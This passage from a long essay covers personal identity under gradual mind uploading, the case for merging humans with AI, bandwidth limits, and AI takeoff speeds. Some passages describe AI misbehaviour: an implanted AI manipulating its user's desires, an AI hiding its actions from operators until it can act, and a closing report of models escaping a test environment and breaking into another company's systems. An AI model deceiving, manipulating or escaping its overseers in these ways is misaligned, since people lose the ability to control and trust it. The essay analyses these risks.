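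Chalmers's argument makes that hesitation difficult to justify. If replacement over eight years is safe, replacement over hours seems safe too, then over minutes, then seconds, and finally all at once. Anyone who accepts slow replacement but rejects instant replacement has to claim that the half-replaced stages preserve the person's identity. People often reason this way about the ship of Theseus, saying that it remains the same ship after its owners replace every plank over the years, whereas a copy built from scratch is a new one. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best reply, though he doubts that what holds for ships also holds for people.

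Philosophers are split on a closely related case. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 of them whether a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and rebuilt it from new matter. Of those surveyed, 38% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Chalmers expects the public to be less divided about gradual uploading, because people will see friends and relatives come through it and behave normally. He is probably right, but the friends and relatives would behave normally whether or not they had survived.

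### Parfit's spectra

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought people were asking the wrong question. Parfit (1987) describes the Physical Spectrum, a range of cases in which exact duplicates replace anything from none to all of a person's cells. The person at the far end is just like the original, as Dave is after 100 months.

In Derek Parfit's Combined Spectrum thought experiment, body and mind both change. Scientists have recorded the film star Greta Garbo's cells at age 30, and in each successive case they replace a little more of Parfit with her. The resulting person is clearly Parfit at the start of the spectrum and clearly not Parfit at the end. In the middle cases, he can ask whether he is about to die, but "there is no answer to this question", as the University of Notre Dame quotes him.

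This is a problem for Dave's argument. If a 1% change never produced a different person, Parfit would still exist at the far end, as a perfect replica of Greta Garbo. So small steps alone cannot guarantee survival. A defender of gradual uploading has to add that Dave's memories and character stay the same throughout, while Parfit's do not. Someone who believes in souls could instead answer Parfit by saying there is a sharp boundary that nobody can detect.

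In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) also denied that identity is what matters in survival. He imagined a scanner that sends a man's blueprint to Mars, where a machine builds a replica of him, but that also damages the man's heart. The replica promises the dying man to love his wife, raise his children and finish his book. Parfit argued that although the replica is clearly somebody else, being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival", because what matters is that someone continues a person's memories, intentions and character. These connections come in degrees, so survival in the sense that matters can be partial.

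By that standard Moravec's operation looks good, since it copies the patient exactly. The operation belongs to the Physical Spectrum, but her life afterward is much closer to the Combined Spectrum, because her mind soon changes too. In Moravec's account, she speeds herself up a thousandfold, gets bored, and edits her program to delay boredom. Her thoughts become more involved, so she enlarges her short-term memory. She then enlarges her long-term memory, because each month now feels like most of a century. Later she exchanges memories and skills with others, until she remembers mostly other people's experiences.

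*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people who hope to become posthuman usually care about their own survival, which makes sense only if identity is something more than physical and psychological patterns. But they usually believe the change is possible because they think identity is just such a pattern.

### Schneider's warning and the functionalist reply

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that people who merge with AI might die without knowing it. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an extract in Nautilus from her book *Artificial You* (2019), she argues against what she calls patternism, the view that a person is the pattern of computation in her brain. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. Schneider takes a counterexample from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has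 an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up as the android, but climbs out of the scanner still ill. He and the android both have his pattern, but they cannot both be him. Schneider considers also requiring that a person follow a continuous path through space and time, but then nobody could survive by being copied into a machine.

That requirement counts less against gradual replacement inside the skull, because no second Jake appears and the path has no gap. Schneider gives two other reasons to doubt that a person would survive it. If a person is essentially their brain, replacing it kills them, even if surgeons do it slowly. If a person is essentially their psychology, too many changes to memory or personality could break their psychological continuity, even if the brain remains.

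Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, also object that a program is an abstract list of instructions, while a mind exists in time and causes things to happen. A functionalist can reply that a mind is a physical system organised in a certain way, not a list of instructions, and that a computer running an emulation is as physical as a brain. A functionalist can also answer the problem of the two Jakes by saying, with Parfit, that one life has branched into two. Schneider's point that one person cannot be two still stands, but it matters less if what Jake cares about continues in both.

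Cody Turner and Schneider offer advice for people who cannot settle these disputes. They imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells Merge, a bundle of enhancements that gradually transfers all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Because theories of personal identity disagree about whether the customer would survive, they recommend "metaphysical humility", meaning that she should not bet her life on any one theory. They argue that enhancements should supplement healthy brain tissue rather than replace it, and that regulators should require sellers to explain the identity debate, much as hospitals arrange counselling before genetic tests.

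This makes sense for a healthy customer, who would otherwise go on living. It makes less sense for Jake, whose brain will soon fail anyway, because even a small chance of survival may be better than none.

Schneider is more hopeful about settling the question of consciousness. She proposes that doctors put chips in brain areas responsible for consciousness and ask patients whether anything is missing. This could reveal a chip that performs the neurons' function badly. But Chalmers considered a similar experiment and predicted that a patient with a perfect chip would report no change. The patient would report this whether or not Chalmers is right about consciousness, so we cannot use the test to choose between his view and that of the biological theorists.

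### Ten upgrades, each with consent

Turner and Schneider acknowledge that leaving the brain in place does not solve the problem of psychological change. Suppose Ruth, a chemist, spends 20 hours a week with her family. A clinic offers her ten upgrades, one at a time, without removing any brain tissue. Each makes her a better chemist, but takes up two of her weekly hours with her family and makes her care slightly less about the remaining ones.

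At the start, an hour with her family is worth 4 points to her, and each upgrade lowers that by 0.4. The first upgrade improves her chemistry by 10 points, the second by 9, and so on down to 1.

| Upgrade | Gain | Cost of two hours, by her values at the time | Cost of two hours, by her original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 2nd | 9 | 7.2 | 8 |
| 4th | 7 | 5.6 | 8 |
| 7th | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |
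| 10th | 1 | 0.8 | 8 |
| All ten | 55 | 44.0 | 80 |

Ruth approves every upgrade because she gains more than she loses from each one, judged by her values at the time. She loses 80 points and gains 55 from all ten upgrades when they are judged by her original values, so she would have refused them as a package. By the end, she spends no time with her family and places no value on doing so. If she is asked to look back, she will say that she gained 55 points and lost nothing.

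By her original values, the third upgrade breaks even, so she should stop after the second or third. But after the second, an hour with her family is worth only 3.2 points to her. The third would then gain her 8 points and lose her 6.4, so she takes it. Nobody has lied to her, and she has not miscalculated. If she can foresee this at the start and has no way to bind her later self, she is choosing between no upgrades and all ten. She should then refuse even the first, although it would have been worth having on its own.

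A slow merger could consist largely of choices like these. A slower pace would give Ruth more time to think before each upgrade, but she would judge the fourth by values that the first three had changed.

### Whose judgement should count?

The earlier person's view should not always prevail. Someone who starts out cruel and slowly becomes kind might also have refused the whole change in advance, but few people would wish that she had been able to prevent it. The judgment should depend on how the values changed. If Ruth had come to care less about her family because she learned something about them, her earlier self could have weighed that reason. Instead, her values changed as a side effect of a product, and she would have come to approve of the upgrades whether or not they were good for her. Her satisfaction at the end is therefore weak evidence that they were, about as weak as the evidence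 from Moravec's button.

Theories of identity answer only part of this question. Chalmers thinks a person can survive a complete overhaul of her mind if it happens one component at a time and each stage is reasonably continuous with the last. On that view Ruth is alive at the end, and she is also alive if a person is essentially her brain. But she has lived through a loss, and her survival does not show that she was right to agree to the changes.

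Parfit's view bears more directly on Ruth's consent. Suppose each upgrade preserves 90% of her existing psychological connections. After ten upgrades, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) remain. Ruth is closely connected to herself before and after each upgrade, but the last Ruth is only weakly connected to the first, so she has little standing to approve the sequence on the first Ruth's behalf. The first Ruth is also making decisions for someone who is partly another person. If there is no self at all, as some Buddhists hold, the question of whether Ruth survives does not arise. Only the effects on everyone's lives remain to be considered, including those on her family, who lose 20 hours a week with her and have no say in the decision.

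Ruth is best placed to judge the whole sequence of upgrades before the first one, provided she knows where it leads. She could set a limit and ask a doctor to hold her to it, as some psychiatric patients do when they sign instructions for a future crisis. But she should not have the authority to undo the upgrades against the later Ruth's will, because the later Ruth would have to live through the reversal.

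Turner and Schneider's disclosure rule would help a customer only if it covered all ten upgrades at once. A customer who buys Merge at least sees the five-year plan before she signs, but a clinic that sold the same changes separately could describe each one honestly without ever mentioning their combined effect.

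## Merger as a defence against superintelligent AI, since 2014

Elon Musk and Sam Altman argue for merging with machines because they think people who stay as they are will lose out to superintelligent AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already considered brain implants in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as one possible way to make people far more intelligent, but he doubted that healthy people would gain much from them. Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink two years later.

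### The case for merging

Musk's argument for merging with AI is that people communicate too slowly. At a conference in June 2016, he said that people risked becoming something like house cats to a much more intelligent AI, and suggested adding a digital layer to the brain. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), quotes him as saying in 2018 that Neuralink's long-term purpose was to let people be "symbiotic with AI". He said "We have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he added that even a benign AI would get bored waiting for a person's next few words, and compared the experience to talking to a tree.

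In *The Merge*, Altman wrote that two species will clash if both want to be dominant, since only one can be. He wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, people might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Altman was blunter in a 2016 interview with The New Yorker, quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, where he said that without a merge, "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us".

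Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, made a more cautious case in early 2024. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, he imagines everyone directing the equivalent of a company of a thousand AI experts. He thinks people will probably need to augment their brains to keep up with their output. He expects them to use earphones, headsets and other non-surgical devices, though he allows that a better user interface might be enough. Ball says nobody knows whether any of this would let people keep pace with AI, but he thinks they may lose their leading position if they do not try.

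Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody will build superintelligent AI, because nobody can hold back technical progress for long.
2. If the AI stays separate from people, the two will compete for control and people will lose.
3. People and AI that form a single system have no reason to compete.
4. To form one, they must exchange information much faster than speech and typing allow.
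5. Implants or wearable devices can provide that speed before superintelligence arrives.
6. The combined system will still do what its human members want.

Musk focuses on bandwidth and Altman on conflict, but both arguments depend on the last premise, and neither man gives much reason to believe it. Altman's own example of merger, through phones and social media, counts against it because the human is not in charge there. He admitted that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do.

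### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister tested the premise about bandwidth by estimating how much information people use when they act, which they put at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can identify one thing among about a million (2²⁰), so a player of Twenty Questions who thinks of something within a few seconds has made a choice of about 20 bits.

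Their main example is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute, or two a second. With five letters to a word and Shannon's estimate of about one bit to a letter, that comes to

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

Typists depend on the predictability of English, and slow down sharply when copying random letters. The calculation leaves out how hard the typist hits each key, because that makes no difference to the text.

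The fingers might limit typing speed, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder took 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Competitors spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it, whereas they would spend far less time looking if hands were much slower than minds. Memory contests give similar results. The 2018 record holder memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second.

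The figure of 10 bits per second is a rounded value for a wide range. Zheng and Meister list twelve activities, including memorising binary digits at about 5 bits per second and recognising objects at 30 to 50. The rate also depends on what is counted. Speech carries about 39 bits per second when measured by its sounds but only about 13 when measured by its words, according to figures collected in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). All of these rates are far below the megabit per second that Musk has predicted for implants.

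The senses take in information far faster. A single light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. The brain reduces this to the ten or so bits per second that affect what a person does. Zheng and Meister do not claim to know why. One suggestion they discuss is that thinking follows one path at a time because brains evolved to steer a body that could go in only one direction at a time.

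In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being", Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that people have a rich inner life they could express through a faster outlet. A person could do any of about a thousand (2¹⁰) things in the next second, so she feels as if she could do them all at once, but in practice she does them one after another. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could use a telephone instead. Neuralink's cursor record of 11.32 bits per second is close to their figure, although one record on one task cannot confirm a general limit.

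### Is thought itself the limit?

Paradromics, which makes implants with high data rates and so has a commercial interest in the answer, published a reply. In Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, the company calculates how much information it takes to describe a moving body. It assumes 14 groups of joints, ten possible positions for each and ten samples a second:

14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

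This estimate assumes that every joint can jump to any position every tenth of a second, independently of the others. A walker's knees follow a regular pattern, so the real figure must be lower. Still, moving a body clearly takes more information than the walker's conscious decisions do. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei made the same point to Zimmer (2024) of The New York Times, saying that the total would be far higher if it included the unconscious control of movement, but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

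Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains how both figures can be right. A skilled cuber decides only a few times a second which face to turn. Carrying out each turn then depends on practised movements, the spinal cord, the sense of touch and the mechanics of the cube. An implant could make the turning faster or more reliable, but the cuber would still have to decide which face to turn.

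Paradromics also objects that a life is more than a series of decisions. It imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball to the left on seeing a cat and to the right on seeing a dog. If a computer names the animal, the player says "left" and a robot throws the ball, the player conveys the same bit of information but loses the fun of the game. This is a good reason to give a blind or paralysed patient more than a voice assistant, but it does little to support merger as a defence against AI, which depends on how fast people can judge and direct what machines do. Paradromics concedes that the finding seems to undermine stories of transcendence through implants, because those stories assume that the body is what limits the mind.

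Other evidence suggests that people's information rate is not fixed. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) reports that when people followed a moving target, their rate rose as the task became harder. The study counted only the surprises they had to correct for. People may therefore have some spare capacity, but Musk's argument needs a gain of many thousandfold.

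Nobody has ruled out a faster stream of thought that never reaches the muscles. Jiang accepts that its size is an open question. The question is hard to settle because researchers can measure a thought only if the person does something with it. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, told Scientific American that perhaps no neural engineering could get around the limit.

Jiang points out that even if an implant can tap a much faster inner stream of thought, much of what it picks up will not be anything the user means to say. A speech decoder has to distinguish the words she is trying to say from those she is reading silently, imagining or holding back. The more the implant records, the more of these unintended words it captures. Its designers can make it wait for her approval, which takes time but makes clear that the output is what she wants. If they let it act without approval, it may act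 on an impulse she had already rejected.

### One person and a thousand AI systems

Suppose an AI system writes 80 words a second, which is a plausible speed for a language model. At five letters to a word and one bit to a letter, the comparison with the typist looks like this:

| Writer | Words per second | Bits per second | Multiple of the typist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert typist | 2 | 10 | 1 |
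| One AI system | 80 | 400 | 40 |
| A thousand AI systems | 80,000 | 400,000 | 40,000 |

A person who reads four words a second would need 20 seconds to read what one system writes in one second. If a thousand such systems wrote all day, she could read one word in 20,000 of their output. An implant that let her read ten times faster would raise that to one in 2,000.

The comparison exaggerates the gap in one respect, because she would learn no more from a thousand copies that all give the same answer than from one. It also leaves out the computation that never appears as text. But it shows why a faster connection would not let her follow everything. She would have to rely on samples or summaries, and another AI would probably write the summaries.

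A person does not need to follow everything to be in control. Ten bits are enough to choose one plan out of 1,024, and heads of government direct millions of people with a few decisions a day. Control depends on whether the person understands the plans well enough to pick the right one, and whether anyone carries out that choice. If the AI drew up all 1,024 plans to suit itself, a faster way of choosing among them would not help. So Musk is wrong to treat low bandwidth as the main obstacle to control, and his critics cannot conclude from low bandwidth alone that people will lose it.

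### The same devices outside the skull

Bostrom objected that people could get most of the benefit of implants by using the same computers outside the body, without the risk of infection or bleeding. The eye already brings in information very quickly, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting it. He also noted that faster input would do little for thinking unless the parts of the brain that interpret it improved too. Zheng and Meister reach a similar conclusion about most paralysed people, who can still hear and speak and so could direct a robot with a few words, especially if it learned to guess what they usually want.

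Ball more or less accepts this objection, since he expects wearable devices to be enough. The best reply in defence of implants is that they might one day add thinking capacity instead of a faster connection. Serruya (2026), in *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere*, proposes something similar for patients. He describes an orthopaedic surgeon who lost much of the left side of his brain, and his fluent speech, to a stroke. No implant can decode speech from destroyed tissue, so Serruya wants to connect the surviving cortex to a system outside the skull that would do some of the lost tissue's work. This system could be made of electronics or living cells.

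Serruya agrees that a better connection does not make a brain think faster. He compares adding electrodes to adding USB ports to a computer, which does not speed up its processor. He proposes experiments with epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in their brains, comparing simple links between brain areas with modules that do their own computation. If only the modules help, the patients needed more computation as well as a connection.

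This would be a much better argument for implants than Musk's, but so far it is only a plan to restore lost abilities, not to exceed normal ones. It would also make the question of control harder, because somebody else would have built the part that does the extra thinking, and the patient might struggle to tell its suggestions from her own thoughts.

### Why competition might remove the human half

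Ball expects people who merge to outcompete those who do not, "perhaps comically so". For merger to work as a defence against superintelligence, however, merged people must also be able to compete with AI working alone.

Suppose a company's AI prepares a decision in one minute and a manager takes nine minutes to check it. An interface that makes the manager three times as fast cuts the total from ten minutes to four, so the company beats rivals whose managers have no interface. But a rival that skips the check needs only one minute, which makes it four times as fast. If the AI then becomes ten times faster, the company with the interface takes 3.1 minutes and the rival takes 0.1, which makes the rival 31 times as fast. The same competitive pressure that leads managers to merge with the AI later leads owners to leave the managers out.

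The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister note that when AI programs play the strategy game StarCraft against people, the organisers slow the programs to a human rate of action to keep the contest fair. Businesses and armies will not slow their machines for each other without an agreement. Zheng and Meister expect engineers to redesign roads for much faster machines once the last human driver has retired, and they advise people to stay off those roads, as snails should stay off motorways.

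The manager's nine minutes are still worthwhile if she catches expensive mistakes, and she may know things about customers that nobody has written down. Ball thinks a closer connection could give AI access to this kind of knowledge. That is a reason to connect her for a while, but once the AI has learned what she knows, the company has less reason to keep her. She will also catch fewer mistakes as the AI improves.

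The best reply to the objection is probably a law requiring human approval for important decisions. It would have to bind competitors in other countries too, and inspectors would have to check that the approval was real. If governments can manage that, the claim that nobody can restrain AI development looks weaker. Altman's essay has the same difficulty, because he writes that the process probably cannot be stopped but ends by calling for worldwide coordination.

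### Connecting to an AI does not align it

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Strad, a newcomer to the subject, expresses the hope behind the last premise, that making AI part of people would tie its motives to theirs more firmly than programming could. Strad also asks whether being connected to a superintelligence would give anyone control of it.

Connecting a person's brain to an AI lets each influence the other, but does not determine which has more influence. Suppose engineers train an AI to maximise its user's approval and connect it to her through an implant that can both read from and write to her brain. The AI can earn her approval by doing what she wants, but also by changing what she wants or stimulating the feeling of approval directly. If one of these other methods is easier and nothing in its training rules it out, the AI will tend to find it. Before she had the implant,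 the AI could influence her only with words and pictures, which she could ignore.

Altman's argument for merging faces a dilemma. If the AI already cares about people, the conflict he fears need not arise, and people can be safe without merging. If it does not care about them, connecting it to their brains gives it more power over them. Calling humans and AI one team does not change the goals of either, and members of human teams sometimes betray each other.

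The reply has to assume a partly aligned AI, which may well be the realistic case. Such an AI would do roughly what people want but make mistakes that they need to correct. An implant that detected surprise or discomfort could show the AI that something was wrong before the user could put it into words. Ball suggests that an AI with enough brain data might describe a person's wishes better than she could herself. This could help with alignment, but only if she can reject the description, since otherwise the AI's account of her wishes would replace her own. Engineers would also have to make the AI respond properly to such signals, which is a large part of the alignment problem. The implant would only need to read brain activity, not alter it.

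An AI that runs partly on human brains might protect them because it needs them, but that reason would last only until computers, which are easier to copy and repair, could do the same work.

### Russell's objection

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake earlier. He thought researchers should change how they design AI so that it remains uncertain about what people want and defers to them.

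Supporters of merging can answer that it may be too late to correct the mistake. If several companies are going to build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, refusing surgery on principle gains a patient nothing. Ball would add that his version involves no surgery. Both answers are fair. Russell's remark shows how much the case for merging depends on the first premise, though it does not show that merging would fail. Surgery for billions of healthy people is a reasonable precaution only if it is easier to arrange than safer AI or slower development, and it would need years of trials, many thousands of surgeons and almost everyone's consent.

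### Risks from the devices themselves

Papers from 2020 and 2021 argue that brain-computer interfaces could be an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes a catastrophe for all of humanity more likely without itself being the catastrophe. The dangers they discuss are manipulation, intrusion by outsiders and lasting authoritarian rule.

Dictators have trouble finding out who opposes them, because people can obey in public and disagree in private. Jiang describes an advanced implant as a probe that could pick up attention, emotion and preferences before the user has expressed them. A government with access to these signals could identify opponents who had not yet said or done anything. If the implants could also write to the brain, the government might try to make those opponents more content. Resistance would then be hard even to start, and a regime that had relied on fear could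 last much longer. Ball, who is generally suspicious of regulation, wants stronger legal protection for personal data partly for this reason, and asks what a subpoena or a search warrant would mean for data about someone's thoughts.

Today's implants are far from capable of this, and a government that wants to monitor its citizens will learn more from their phones. But merger can protect humanity only if a large share of people take part, with devices that read and write far more than today's. A hostile government, a criminal or an unaligned AI could do the most damage under those same conditions. Keeping some devices read-only and some people unconnected would reduce the danger, but would also make the merger less complete.

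### Who would be on the team?

In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) doubts the motives of those who promote merging. Torres calls their outlook "digital eschatology", a belief about the end of the world in which digital beings rightly replace biological ones. Torres cites Altman's remark that he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud, and his arrangement with Nectome, a company that hopes to make this possible after his death. Uploaded people would have no bodies and could share memories, so Torres would classify them as a new species. On this view, a merger that saved everyone by uploading them would still end *Homo sapiens*. Truthdig calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist" for the same reason.

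Torres treats the most extreme of Altman's versions of the merge as the real one. In his essay, Altman also mentions electrodes and close friendship with a chatbot, and he defines the team by its members' concern for one another rather than by what they are made of. Torres also writes that, by Altman's own account, ordinary people will be enslaved and eliminated in the best case, but Altman's remark about enslavement described what would happen without a merge.

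Torres's stronger objection concerns who would own the computers and who would be allowed to join. Altman's argument supports peace only among those who merge. People who could not afford to merge, or did not want to, would face a combined system of machines and richer people, and the argument does not cover how that system would treat them. Torres expects the billionaires who control the technology to keep others out, a prediction about their character that cheap mass-market devices might prove wrong. Even then, those who declined to merge would still face the combined system. Ball wants people to be free to opt out, but doubts that market forces alone would allow it, and thinks governments will eventually have to protect those who do.

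The promoters' commercial interests are easier to establish than their beliefs about AI catastrophe. Musk owns an AI company and an implant company, and Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs. Each would profit from both the technology he warns about and the remedy he proposes. This does not make their arguments wrong, but it is a good reason to want evidence from people with no financial interest in either.

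Torres also worries that everyday reliance on chatbots is getting people used to the more radical kind of merger. Torres asked a class of 350 students to raise their hands if they knew of a classmate who had used AI to write an entire assignment, and two-thirds did. The show of hands is weak evidence of how many students had done it, since many could have been thinking of the same few classmates. Torres offers no evidence that such habits make anyone more willing to accept a brain implant.

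### Smarter alignment researchers

A more modest proposal is to make some researchers more intelligent before anyone builds a superintelligence, so that they could work out how to align it. This avoids most of these objections. The researchers would not have to keep up with superintelligent AI, because it would not exist yet, and the plan would not need mass surgery or an unaligned AI connected to anyone's brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once wanted to bring about the singularity as soon as possible, now favours halting the most advanced AI work and making people smarter first.

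The difficulty is time. Suppose alignment needs 20 more years of work at today's pace, superintelligence is 10 years away, and an enhancement that doubles researchers' output becomes available in year 8. By year 10 they will have done

8 + (2 × 2) = 12 years' worth of work

which leaves them 8 short. To finish in the two years they have with the enhancement, they would need to work six times as fast, not twice. If governments delayed superintelligence by four years, the doubling would be enough, because 8 + (6 × 2) = 20. The plan therefore works much better together with a slowdown than as a replacement for one. The invented numbers are also generous to it, since no implant has yet made a healthy person more intelligent, and companies would need years of trials to show that one was safe and effective.

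An enhancement would also be useful to the people who build AI. If it sped up their work as much as it sped up alignment research, superintelligence would arrive sooner. In the example, doubling the speed of both groups from year 8 would bring superintelligence forward from year 10 to year 9, and alignment researchers would have completed only 10 years' worth of work by then. Anyone who offered the enhancement would have to restrict it to alignment researchers, but many of them work for the same companies as the people who build AI, and some do both jobs.

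Bostrom's point about external devices applies here too. Alignment researchers can already use AI systems to write code, run experiments and search for errors, without surgery or waiting for trials. They have to check the results, and the harder the problem, the less certain they can be of noticing a flaw in an AI's proposed solution. More intelligent researchers would be better at noticing flaws, which is the best reason to want them, but the AI systems they would need to check are improving much faster than any method of making people more intelligent.

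## How fast the transition would be

Safer implants, smarter alignment researchers and better laws all take years to prepare. Whether people will have those years depends on how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence, a period called the takeoff. Writers have used "slow takeoff" to mean anything from a few years to several centuries.

### What counts as slow

In a talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff from a hard one. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. He classed Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts as soft takeoffs. A hard takeoff lasts perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. Vinge considered it plausible, even likely, and compared its warning signs to those of an avalanche or an earthquake. An innocent experiment or the last stage of an arms race might set it off. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff.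 He recommended intelligence amplification because it might let researchers keep up with events near the end, even if it did not slow those events down.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has three categories. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries, so Vinge's soft takeoff counts as moderate. Bostrom also proposed a formula, which *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the book, gives as

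rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose AI does all the work, so that the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If improvement stays just as hard, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year.

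In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano preferred an economic test. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in *n* years requires annual growth of 2^(1/*n*) − 1.

| World output doubles in | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| About 23 years, roughly the present rate | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
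| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore include four years of growth at about six times today's rate. The world economy has never come close to growing that fast. By Bostrom's definitions, it would probably be a moderate takeoff.

However, a slow takeoff would be normal if judged by how sharply growth speeds up. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, looked for times when world output doubled in *n* years without having doubled before in 4*n* years or less. He found two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other probably between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution did not meet this test. History since 3000 BC therefore supports Christiano's view, but estimates of Stone Age output are very rough, and a change as basic as agriculture may be the better comparison for superintelligence.

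### A sudden jump or a steep climb

Robin Hanson expected a transition similar to the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Hanson argued that many people would improve many technologies over decades or longer. Each invention would help others make the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. On this view, people would first see new AI products spread through one industry after another.

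Christiano expects the transition to take less time but to come with plenty of warning. He argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so somebody will build it first. AI slightly weaker than the most powerful kind should already have enormous economic and military effects. The first sign would be economic growth of tens of per cent a year, and superintelligence would follow a few years later. A slow takeoff in this sense means AI changes the world sooner, because its large effects begin before superintelligence.

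Yudkowsky disputes the assumption that slightly weaker AI would have only slightly smaller effects. Chimpanzee brains are much like human brains, but chimpanzees have not travelled even a tenth of the way to the Moon. A nuclear reactor just short of a chain reaction produces hardly any power. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have good reason to wait until it could hide all of them, at which point it might act at once. Regulation would also limit AI's visible effect on the economy, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months. In the scenario he considers most likely, the economy keeps growing at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds.

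Christiano replies that companies try to make every AI system as useful as they can, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky disagrees because he thinks human evolution shows that a few changes to a brain can open up many abilities at once. Engineers might find such a change even if they were not looking for it.

Each of them has been partly right so far. Companies have sold a long series of useful AI systems, none of them superintelligent, which fits Christiano's argument. But AI has barely affected the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

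Slow growth now does not rule out a smooth takeoff either. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output and that part quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3%:

| Year | AI part | Everything else | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 | |
| 1 | 4 | 102 | 106 | 6% |
| 2 | 16 | 105 | 121 | 14% |
| 3 | 64 | 108 | 172 | 42% |
| 4 | 256 | 111 | 367 | 113% |

The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but the total more than doubles in the fourth year without having doubled over any earlier four-year period. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Anyone who watched only the total would have about two years of clear warning.

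### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman expects a soft takeoff and thinks it has begun. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". He also wrote that people were already "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. He expected AI systems with novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots doing real-world tasks in 2027. By 2035, he thought, there might be "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces", and some people would decide to "plug in".

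In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman argued that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, so living through it should feel manageable. If each doubling takes as long as the last, people who coped with earlier doublings have some reason to expect to cope with the next. But Altman also suggested that AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or even in a month, which would be 10 or 120 times today's pace. The calm of the past few years is poor evidence of how that would feel. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complained that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it will not.

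Altman called AI's help with AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code without human involvement. In July 2026 he went further, saying on the podcast Relentless, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). A few days earlier, Elon Musk had posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

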